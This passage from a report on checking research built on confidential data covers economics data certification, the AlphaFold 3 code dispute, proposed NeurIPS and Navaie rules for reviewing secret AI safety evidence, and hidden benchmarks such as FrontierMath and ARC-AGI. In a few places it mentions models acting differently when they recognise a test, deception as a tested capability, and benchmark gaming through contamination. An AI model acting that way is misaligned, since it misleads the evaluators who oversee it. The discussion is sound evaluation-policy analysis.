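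The report goes to the Data Editor, who decides whether the paper passes. Pérignon, whose agency has done around 80 checks for AEA and Royal Economic Society journals, thinks the editor's role is essential because an outside checker may not know the standards of the field. Sending the report to the editor also prevents authors from hiding a bad one from the journal, which they can do with a voluntary certificate.

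Over the twelve months to November 2023, authors told the Data Editor 112 times that they might be able to share data privately. The team pursued 86 of these offers and asked third parties for data in 22 cases, with some overlap between the two groups. It got access in 84 cases. This is a high success rate, but most of these cases involved authors who had offered to help. The team outsources checks less often. Between December 2020 and December 2021, it checked 415 manuscripts and sent only 11 to third parties.

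A few companies refuse even to be named. *What to do when you have private, even anonymous data* (2026), by the AEA Data Editor, Vilhuber, points out that a fraudster would also start by claiming a secret source. There were five such papers in the previous twelve months. Vilhuber usually speaks to a company representative by phone or video, confirms the person's identity by other means, and asks how the authors got the data and whether others could. He then gives the journal's editor his opinion. If the paper appears, a footnote on the title page tells readers that the Data Editor learned the provider's identity and verified that the agreement and the access were legitimate. He keeps some of his checks secret and admits that there are probably ways to game the process. Readers have to trust him, but he has no stake in the paper.

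### Data that only one team can see

Vilhuber argues that the real obstacle to checking is exclusive access, not confidentiality. If only one researcher or team can ever use the data, the author knows that nobody else can rerun the analysis. The AEA therefore asks whether anyone besides the authors could get access, and holds that others should be able to repeat the application procedure. If no one else is likely to get access, the journal's checker can at least be the second person to see the data.

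He has a stake in this conclusion, since he runs such checks and chairs CASD's scientific council. His cases support the narrower point that outsiders can often check confidential data. For example, his team examined eBay's transaction records under a non-disclosure agreement, with unrestricted access. But the authors had arranged the contact, and he doesn't know whether anyone else will get the same access.

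Suppose an AI company states that fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions from a public test appear in its model's training data, and publishes the search program but keeps the data secret. This would fall short of the AEA's usual standard, because the company can't describe how an independent researcher could apply for access to the data. The sensitivity of the data is a weak reason to refuse access, given that France lets accredited outsiders analyse tax and criminal records. A company has other reasons to refuse, such as competition and the risk of copyright suits. Vilhuber notes that journals and research funders can press academics to share data but have little power over private firms.

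Exclusive access does more harm here than in most economics. Economists can test a finding about wages in France on wages in Italy, but the only way to verify whether the test questions are in this company's training data is for someone else to search the same files.

CASD already has some experience with company data. Silberman reports that Meta signed a contract in 2023 to make Facebook data available to researchers through the centre, while talks continued on an independent body to examine their requests. That contract was a pilot ahead of the Digital Services Act, a European law that obliges large platforms to open data to researchers. A second contract, in 2024, covers up to seven projects on Instagram data. Seven is a small number, but the contracts show that a technology company can put valuable data in a neutral centre when it has a reason to. In this example, no comparable pressure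 applies to training data.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

A certifier who runs the same code on the same data will reproduce any mistakes or fabrication in them. If a ministry recorded wages in the wrong units, the certifier's tables will match the published ones even though both are wrong. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and COVID-19 deaths that relied on records from a company called Surgisphere. Its authors retracted it two weeks later because Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers the full dataset. If Surgisphere had handed over a fabricated file, a rerun would have confirmed the paper's numbers. To detect fabrication, someone has to find out where the data came from, as Vilhuber tries to do with anonymous companies. He may also compare their data with public sources.

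A paper with poor methods can pass the check just as easily. Pérignon describes rerunning the code as "entirely distinct" from judging a paper's scientific merit, which remains the job of editors and referees. In *Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, an early account of the French scheme, Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues describe pairing a software specialist with an expert from the field of the paper being checked. CASD's description of the service for users mentions only the accredited cascad employee.

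The paper that earned the RRR grade examines how far apart the estimates were when 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same financial data. Every team could in principle have earned a certificate for its own answer, but many would have failed. Pérignon reports that when cascad reran the teams' code on the raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52 per cent of the time. Certification would have separated careful teams from careless ones, but it couldn't have shown which of the careful teams was right.

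A certificate also does not show that a finding holds elsewhere. Vilhuber calls research on a single anonymous firm or city an "N of 1" case, interesting but in need of generalisation. A company's secret test of its own model has the same weakness. A certifier could confirm that the model scored 62 per cent on the company's questions without learning how it would score on questions written by others.

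### Certifying a large model

The obvious difference is the amount of computing needed. Vilhuber already regards an economics paper that needs 20,000 core-hours (one processor core running for 20,000 hours) as hard to check. CASD's equipment is modest by AI standards. For a health project with tens of terabytes of records, CASD supplied two Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the two would need about 400 years to repeat a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Certifiers are therefore not going to retrain a large model to check a company's claim about how it made the model.

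Rerunning a test on the finished model is far cheaper, and most published claims concern test scores. But a company is unlikely to send its weights to an outside data centre, so the certifier would more realistically follow the AEA's practice of working on a server that already holds the confidential files. This would lose the main strength of the French arrangement, which is that CASD gets its data from a ministry with no stake in the paper. An AI company would supply the model, the server and the claim, so the certifier would need some proof that the server was running the stated model.

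Portugal's central bank has a cheaper arrangement, though it has a drawback for AI. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (Guimarães, 2023) explains that outside researchers write their code on a deliberately distorted copy of the bank's data. Bank staff check that the code reproduces the researchers' results on that copy, then run it on the real data, usually within two or three working days. Similarly, outside testers could develop a test on a public model and have a company run it on a secret one. But the researchers in Portugal can rely on bank staff because the bank usually has no reason to prefer one result over another, whereas an AI company would be testing its own product.

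Certifiers would also have to compare results differently. A cascad certifier looks for identical numbers, but an AI agent's score can move by several percentage points between runs of the same set-up. The company and the certifier would need to agree beforehand on the number of runs and the largest acceptable difference, because setting the margin afterwards could let almost any result pass. Ten runs of a 500-task test means 5,000 attempts, so someone would also have to decide who pays. Pérignon cites an estimate that, in economics, sharing one team among 12 leading journals would cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330.

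Models also change faster than most datasets. In its call for pilot projects, CASD promised to identify the data behind each certificate by source, product and version. A certificate for a model would need to identify the exact weights, filters and settings, and would not cover the next update. Certification at cascad takes 15 to 30 days, so a company might replace the model before the certificate arrived.

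Someone then has to keep the old version, or nobody can repeat the check. Economists faced this problem when the property company Zillow, which had given many academics free access to its records of house sales, closed the programme to new applicants in July 2021. People with existing contracts could carry on, but later readers of the published papers can no longer apply for the data. The AEA's five-year rule is meant for such situations, and an AI company could make the same promise for the weights, questions and logs behind a published score. It would only have to store a copy of the old model and let a certifier run it, not keep offering it to customers.

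## Peer review when a model or its tests cannot be published

The American Economic Association can insist on seeing confidential data because it decides whether to publish a paper. Science journals and AI conferences have the same power over companies that want to publish with them, but they don't always use it. In 2024, *Nature* published a paper about a commercial AI model even though a reviewer had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. Two proposals from 2026 would give reviewers clearer rules, including for papers in which the test is as sensitive as the model.

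### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses it to look for new medicines. Abramson, Adler and colleagues presented the model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The code for its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, was open, and other scientists had extended it in ways DeepMind had not, for instance to run predictions in bulk.

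This time the developers published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run, and withheld the code and the weights. Anyone could use the model on a free website, but only for non-commercial work and at first for only ten predictions a day. At that rate, a test on 400 structures would have taken one user 40 days. The website also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues pointed out in an open letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that users therefore couldn't try new drug-like molecules, although predictions for these were among the paper's central claims.

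Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who co-wrote the letter, was the reviewer who had asked for the code. According to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN, he warned the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake. *Nature* did not show him the revised manuscript before it appeared.

The journal and the developers explained the secrecy differently. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch for *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers biosecurity and ethics when deciding whether authors may withhold code, and then looks for alternatives such as pseudocode. But John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold3 paper, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added biosecurity risk. *AI protein prediction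 tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, published in *Nature*, reports that the company offered only a website in order to balance researchers' access against its commercial interests. Either reason could justify keeping the code off the internet, but neither is a strong reason to keep it from reviewers, who have to treat manuscripts as confidential anyway.

Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this amount of disclosure suited a company website, not a journal. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggested posting the paper as a preprint until the developers released everything needed to reproduce it. *Nature* replied in an editorial that private firms fund most of the world's research and never submit most of it for peer review, so journals should work with them. This argument has some merit, because the pseudocode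 did help other scientists. GEN reports that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from it. But the letter from Wankowicz and colleagues predicted that such work would take months, and that restricted access to the original would make it hard to confirm that a copy performed as well.

Within days, the letter had more than 500 signatures, and the developers responded by promising to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs announced the release on 11 November 2024.

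| Artefact | May 2024 | After the November 2024 release |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | Public | Public |
| Code to run the model | Withheld | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Withheld | Academics only, on request |
| Website | Ten predictions a day, soon raised to 20 | 30 a day by mid-2025 |

Academics had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights, according to Goddard's message to a university mailing list, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). The figure of 30 predictions comes from *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, a study that used the website. In a short *Addendum* (2024) in *Nature*, Abramson and colleagues mentioned the code but not the weights or the conditions for getting them. Academics can now reproduce many of the AlphaFold 3 paper's results, but scientists at drug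 companies, who have the most practical interest in its claims about drugs, can't because they can't get the weights.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason through problems, was easier to review for its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had put the model's weights online eight months earlier, so reviewers and readers could run it. When reviewers asked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, DeepSeek added results on tests published after the model's release. It did not publish the full training data, so readers could check for leaks only indirectly.

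### A secret model and a secret test

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) advises reviewers on papers about products they can't inspect. Under these guidelines, testing such a product can be valid science, but the contribution is weaker the less of the product others can obtain and examine. Authors must fully disclose their scientific instruments, such as metrics, scales and test materials, even if they can't disclose what they are measuring.

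Corvid, the hypothetical model that finds security flaws, would do well under this rule because its owner publishes the test programs and the grading script. Baltes and colleagues would also like the owner to run a model with public weights on the same programs. Other researchers could rerun that model's test and perhaps find a fault in the grading, although they still couldn't check Corvid's own score.

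The guidelines allow some secrecy about prompts, which are arguably instruments too. If an agreement with a company prevents publication, authors may offer summaries and representative examples instead. That is reasonable for a prompt that contains a client's code, but not for the most sensitive safety tests, because even a few well-chosen examples could help an attacker.

### The claims that NeurIPS would check

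In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed rules for such papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that AI researchers disclose most about routine results, such as image recognition scores, and least about claims that a powerful model is safe, even though those claims can affect many more people.

The rules would cover "frontier AI safety claims", which have three features:

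- The claim concerns a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or the paper presents evidence of dangerous abilities in a smaller one.
- The paper argues that the model is safe enough, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A score alone doesn't count.
- Governments, standards bodies or buyers are likely to use the claim, whatever the authors intended.

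A paper could therefore report that a model refused 94 per cent of harmful prompts without coming under the rules, as long as it didn't add that the model was ready for release. Companies could put that conclusion in a press release instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly close this gap by covering any paper that tests a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, whatever the result, but they leave it open for other risks. Their rule also conflicts with their exemption for plain scores, and they don't explain which takes priority.

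Authors of a covered paper would fill in a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would list the artefacts needed to check it, the level of disclosure they want and the main uncertainties. They would also write a scope statement with four parts:

- which version of the model they tested, such as the one on sale or one with its refusals weakened for the test;
- whether they tested it offline or in live use;
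- which surrounding parts were in place, such as filters, monitoring and human checks;
- what could make the result misleading, such as errors by an AI judge or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

If the scope statement is missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited, even if the authors had published every file. The scope statement is also the proposal's answer to critics who say that reproducing a laboratory test reveals little about a model in everyday use. Readers can learn from it what they would have to assume to apply the test result to everyday use, though it can't make the test itself more informative about that use.

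Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the inventory to take several hours for a paper with safety claims. Other authors would only answer one question, which takes minutes. NeurIPS could introduce both documents without setting up confidential review, and on their own they would make many papers easier to judge.

### Three tiers and the claims they support

The proposal sorts claims into three tiers according to who can see the evidence.

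| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone gets the prompts, code, grading rules, data or a substitute, and version identifier | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors see it; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | No outside reviewer; the public gets the claim and an explanation of why neither of the other tiers is possible | Background only, never a conclusion that the model is below a threshold or ready for release |

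Authors in the Restricted tier must weaken their claims to what their evidence can support, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling. For example, a company might want to write that its model "cannot meaningfully help someone make a nerve agent". If nobody outside the company can examine the test, it could write only that it ran an internal test and saw no cause for alarm, and that readers should not base a decision on this result. A paper whose main result depends on a Restricted claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

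Right-scaling can deprive readers of a correct warning or reassurance, because the stronger sentence may be true. But readers cannot tell a correct claim of this kind from a mistaken one. The rule also covers only the paper, so a company could still make the stronger claim in a blog post on the same day and mention that NeurIPS had accepted the work.

Authors may also choose whichever tier suits them. A company could call an embarrassing test dangerous and ask for controlled review to hide it. The proposal lets the panel move such material to the Public tier, and if the authors refuse, the claim would count as weaker in the paper's final review. Requesting secrecy in bad faith could lead to rejection without further review.

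These checks depend on the panel, which would not exist in the first year. During that year, ordinary reviewers would have to judge a written justification without seeing the material. They could spot a claim of safety that doesn't fit its tier, but they couldn't tell whether 2,000 secret prompts were dangerous.

### The confidential panel

From the second year, a panel of five to seven people on three-year terms would examine Controlled evidence. In the main text, Vishwarupe and colleagues restrict membership to staff of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and academics without ties to AI developers. Their detailed rules also allow researchers from independent testing organisations, such as METR, provided no single developer provides most of the organisation's funding. Industry experts could advise the panel but not vote.

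Panel members would have to step aside if they had

- written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years;
- had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation in the past two years;
- held shares in it, beyond what an ordinary index fund would give them;
- an immediate relative who worked there.

These rules address the obvious ways a company could influence the panel, but they don't mention reviewers from a safety institute that tested the same model before its release, perhaps under an agreement the institute wants the company to renew. They would know the model well but would be reviewing a claim close to their own earlier work. Excluding them would shrink a pool of experts that Vishwarupe and colleagues already describe as small.

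To prevent leaks, a host such as a safety institute would keep the evidence on its secure system. Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements and couldn't make local copies. The host would also record who opened what, which helps to trace a leak but can't reverse it. Similar arrangements protect patient records and details of unpatched software flaws, so the risk is manageable for most material.

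NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, so the panel would not see them either. The host would know the names and remove them from the files. This could keep a set of prompts anonymous, but anyone who can query a well-known company's model is likely to recognise it. Members also can't step aside over a conflict of interest if they don't know who wrote the paper, so the host would have to compare the authors with each member's declared interests.

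The panel would publish an adequacy statement of 200 to 500 words in the paper. It would record whether the tier was justified, any caveats about particular claims, recommended limits on the wording, the members who stepped aside and the host. Members would sign by role, not by name. A good adequacy statement would give readers much more information than ACM's artifact badges, which don't cover whether the evidence supports the claim.

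From the third year, every accepted paper with such claims would also carry one of three labels: Publicly Reproducible, Confidentially Reviewed or Restricted Claim. A single label cannot describe a paper whose claims fall into different tiers. A paper could be labelled "Confidentially Reviewed" even if its panel had serious doubts, so readers would still need the statement.

In its pilot, the panel would take at most five papers per conference and spend 40 to 60 hours on each, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. Five papers would take 200 to 300 hours in total. For routine secret material, such as a company's harmless but proprietary test software, a single expert could sign the statement instead. The full panel would have to review anything about CBRN weapons, hacking, deception or large-scale risk.

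### The proposal's worked example

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper, "Constitutional Refusal Training Reduces CBRN Uplift on Frontier-7B Below Critical Capability Threshold". "CBRN uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the training teaches the model to refuse requests for that help. The name "Frontier-7B" suggests a model with 7 billion weights, which would probably fall below the computing threshold. The rules would still apply because the paper reports a test of CBRN uplift.

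Its inventory contains three claims:

- **C1, Controlled:** the model stays below a threshold for medium uplift on 2,400 secret prompts.
- **C2, Public:** the training "reduces refusal-rate" on a public set of prompts from 71 to 94 per cent.
- **C3, Restricted:** 90 days of monitoring in live use suggested no escalation of incidents.

The wording of C2 is wrong, because a change from 71 to 94 per cent is a rise of 23 percentage points. Vishwarupe and colleagues evidently mean that the training made the model refuse more often. Any reader can catch the mistake because the figures are public, but only the panel could have caught it in C1's secret files.

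For C1, the authors tested a version due for launch, with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards. The model answered single questions offline, without tools. The panel receives the prompts, the grading rules, the score for each prompt, the reasons for the threshold and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported within this scope, with three caveats:

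- The AI judge disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8 per cent of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors didn't allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold.
- The test didn't cover a model that works through many steps with tools.
- Nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The judge's errors may not be minor, although the public summary describes these gaps that way. The judge disagreed with the human majority on 16 of the 200 sampled answers (8 per cent). If the human majority was right and the same rate holds across all 2,400 answers, the judge misgraded about 192. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 300.

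The judge's 192 errors could change the conclusion if the model came close enough to the threshold. If the threshold were 240 harmful answers and the judge had counted 150, the model would pass. But if all 192 errors were harmful answers that the judge had missed, the real count would be 342 and the model would fail. The example gives neither the count nor the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the errors matter. An adequacy statement could resolve this without revealing any prompts, by stating whether the conclusion would hold if every likely error counted against it.

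The panel also overlooks the title. C1 doesn't compare the model before and after training, so it can't show that the training reduced anything. C2 does, but it measures refusals rather than the help a determined user could get. A panel that judges claims one by one could miss a conclusion that the authors left out of the inventory.

The time budget also looks tight. At a minute each, reading the 2,400 prompts and answers would take one person 40 hours, which is the lower estimate for the whole panel. The members would have to read a sample, and the statement should then include the sample size.

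### Is the Restricted tier necessary?

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the equipment and software for live tests of CBRN uplift as an example of evidence too dangerous even for confidential review. But elsewhere they propose sending claims about such uplift to a safety institute with chemical and biological expertise. Their C1 is also a CBRN claim, and the panel sees all its prompts. If a government institute may hold this kind of material, danger alone rarely justifies withholding it from everyone.

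Other reasons are more convincing. Secrecy laws may forbid a company to send files to an institute in another country, or a contract may prevent it from sharing a partner's data. The logs behind C3 could contain customers' private conversations, though an institute might be able to inspect them at the company's offices. In other cases the company may simply refuse. NeurIPS would still need a category for these papers, but it should describe them as unreviewed and give the reason, because "restricted" suggests that the evidence is too dangerous to share when it might only be inconvenient.

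Lack of capacity may be the most common reason. If eight papers on weapons or hacking needed the full panel in the first year, three would exceed the limit of five and have to wait, go to a partner organisation under its own procedures or make weaker claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues intend to raise the limit as they learn what reviews cost.

### Navaie's disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a broader code of conduct, called ECAISA, for laboratories and research funders as well as conferences. The code has four levels of disclosure.

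| Navaie's level | What others receive | Nearest NeurIPS tier |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, test procedure and overall results, plus data where the law allows | Public |
| Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks | Part of Controlled |
| Controlled access | Vetted outsiders see the sensitive files | Controlled |
| Delayed release | The public learns now that the files exist and why they are secret, and gets them later | None |

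Redaction should be a separate level because readers can still use most of the document. Delayed release suits secrets that expire, such as an attack on a software flaw its maker is about to repair. AlphaFold 3 was also a delayed release, but its developers promised it only after the protest. Navaie's code would have required them, when they published the paper, to give reasons and a date or condition for reconsidering.

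The ladder has no level for evidence that nobody outside will ever see, which is what the Restricted tier is for. A company could get round this by choosing delayed release and postponing the date indefinitely. Navaie tries to prevent that by making named people responsible for each restriction. A committee consisting of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert must record

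- who could misuse the material, and how;
- how likely and how serious the harm would be;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk enough;
- which level of disclosure they chose;
- when, or under what condition, they will reconsider.

The members sign a public log entry that lists the level, the kinds of files withheld and the review date. Anyone can challenge the restriction, for instance if it continues past that date, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new members. At a company, internal safety staff may replace the outside expert when the subject is proprietary, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer. A standing committee that keeps minutes must review claims used to justify releasing a model.

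Named signatories have more to lose from a careless decision than NeurIPS panel members who sign by role. They may also be easier to pressure, especially if they hope to work with the company again. The lead researcher's seat on the committee is harder to defend, since that person may benefit from the secrecy. The NeurIPS panel is more independent in this respect, but its proposal doesn't require a review date. The two proposals could be combined by having an outside panel judge the evidence and setting a public date for reconsidering each restriction.

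Navaie also proposes random checks to discourage cheating. Conferences and funders would check the files behind randomly chosen papers, and a lottery would select some of the most important safety claims for independent testing. This would catch some authors who had picked a convenient level of disclosure, without requiring a panel to read every submission. Authors would also publish a hash of each important file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that checkers could tell if someone had replaced the file.

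### How rare independent checks are

Navaie examined ten papers, as a pilot for a larger study, to find out whether safety researchers already do any of this. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but only one met the standard for transparency.

Navaie found independent verification in none of the ten papers, but with a sample this small the true share could be as high as 27.8 per cent, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Navaie classified the papers alone, so nobody has measured how consistent the judgements are. The measure may also be too strict, because a paper can't cite a replication that another team publishes later. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, with two people classifying each.

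A separate audit of eight well-known papers adds little. Navaie writes that independent verification scored close to zero in every research area, but the table gives average scores of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four areas. A score of 1 can mean thorough checks by the authors' own team, which may explain the difference.

### Whether anyone will adopt these rules

As of early December 2026, no conference or journal appears to have adopted either scheme. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose introducing theirs over three years. If NeurIPS started in 2027, the panel would review its first papers in 2028 and the labels would follow in 2029. Navaie suggests testing ECAISA at one conference, funder or laboratory and comparing the results with those of a group that keeps its current rules. Without such a test, there is no evidence that either scheme would catch more errors.

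Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies come to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work a credibility that a corporate report lacks, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence. The AlphaFold 3 case partly supports this. The developers wanted a paper in *Nature*, and they released the model after other scientists objected to the terms. But most of the current practice that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe consists of company risk reports and descriptions of new models, which NeurIPS doesn't review. Its rules would affect those documents only indirectly, through the research they cite.

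Navaie sees competition as a further obstacle. If only one laboratory adopts strict rules, it pays for the paperwork and for outsiders to attack its results, while its rivals save the money and move faster. Conferences can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same of every author. Navaie also suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, and that regulators and government buyers ask for the same evidence. Requests from regulators and government buyers would matter most for companies that need permission to sell their models but don't need a conference paper.

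## Benchmarks with hidden questions: FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers use to compare AI models. Test-makers often hide the questions to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions by reasoning. If 30 leak with their answers, it can recall those 30 and solve about 28 of the other 70. Its score rises to about 58, although it is no better at the subject.

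But secrecy also hides faulty questions and grading errors, and outsiders have to trust the test-maker about who else has seen the questions. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has had serious problems of both kinds.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them and can see nearly all the solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on these problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Outside mathematicians would therefore need OpenAI's consent to audit a test that is also used to rank OpenAI's models.

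The public learned this in stages. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission, which Epoch requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. It explained both in January 2025, after contributors and others complained. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work, although the contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them.

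In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't read or enforce a verbal agreement. This one also covered only training, and a developer can benefit from the solutions in other ways, such as by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

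Epoch's remedy was to hold out a set of 50 problems, giving OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. The set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but wrote, as quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

Epoch later held out problems from Tier 4, a harder extension of the benchmark, which gives some evidence on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25 per cent) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11 per cent). Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern. With only eight problems solved, however, chance alone would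 put five or more in the held-out set about 18 per cent of the time, so a small advantage from access could have gone unnoticed.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, when other models scored about 2 per cent. Epoch tested the public version after its release in April 2025 and measured about 10 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* and BusinessGhana report both results. OpenAI has long since replaced o3, but the episode is still a useful example because at least three things changed between the tests.

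- **The model.** ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview of o3 for the same launch. OpenAI later confirmed to it that the released model was different.
- **The computing budget.** Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's published results also included a lower score.
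- **The questions.** Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI may also have used more powerful software around the model.

The change of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 problems included all 180, those 45 answers alone would have earned 15.5 per cent there. Epoch had excluded ten published problems from the 290, and if all ten were among the 45 solved, the minimum would drop to 12 per cent.

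The effects of the model and the computing budget are harder to separate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview's score on an older version of ARC-AGI rose from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. Computing clearly mattered, but OpenAI ran the December mathematics test itself, without Epoch, so outsiders couldn't work out how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the budget. The two scores show that "o3 scores 25 per cent" was a poor guide to the model customers could use, but not that OpenAI misreported its result.

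### Errors in the hidden problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch released on 12 June, describes the corrected benchmark, which has 338 problems, 12 of them public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the others.

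Earlier scores therefore came from a test with many faulty problems, on which even correct answers could have lost marks. In one case that Epoch had fixed in January, its grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which lowered each version's score on a set of 48 problems by about two percentage points.

If more people had been able to read the problems, they would probably have found some of these errors sooner, but publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. One of the ten problems that Epoch made public in early 2025 also contained a mistake, which Epoch didn't correct until January 2026. By then, several models had given the right answer to the problem as written.

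The corrected Tier 4 is now largely too easy for the best models. LLM Reference, which tracks Epoch's published data, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent on the private problems in a run that Epoch started on 29 September 2026. The perfect score is also some evidence that the new answer key is right, at least for problems whose solutions OpenAI hasn't seen, because a model working independently would rarely match a wrong answer.

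### The three question sets of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can learn something new from very little experience. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first version in 2019. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) publishes the scoring formula, which divides a human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where people need 10 scores 1 per cent on that level.

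The foundation divides the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Anyone, but the scores don't count on the official leaderboard |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and the AI companies' servers during a test | Leading commercial models and a few selected open-source entries |
| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of trusted partners | Entries in the annual prize competition |

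When the foundation tests a commercial model, it has to send the games to the company's servers. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires every company to agree not to retain the data, but the foundation accepts that some could still leak over time. The foundation's donors include AI companies. It names all donors publicly and gives none of them special access to the hidden games, whereas OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it paid for.

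The foundation generally accepts commercial models on its official leaderboard only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many customers has less reason to tune its model to one test. This excludes most small laboratories, but they can post their own scores on a community leaderboard. The foundation doesn't verify these scores by default, but it sometimes selects an exceptional open-source entry to check. Its staff then inspect the code, run it on the semi-private set and compare the score with the public one. The two scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

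Fifteen points is a wide margin, and outsiders can't tell which set should produce higher scores. In April 2026 the foundation described the public games as easier than the private ones. In its current policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Either the foundation changed its assessment or one description is wrong, and only someone who has seen both sets could tell which.

The difference matters because the foundation also watches the gap between the two scores for signs of a leak. A leak of the semi-private games would raise scores on them, which should narrow the gap if the public games are easier and widen it if they are harder. The policy mentions only a narrowing gap as a warning.

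The foundation has been more careful than Epoch was about checking its hidden questions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed, sending the rest back to their designers. This rules out games that nobody can solve, though it doesn't prove that the games measure intelligence. Three academics also review the testing policy, but not individual results.

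### Contamination without a leak

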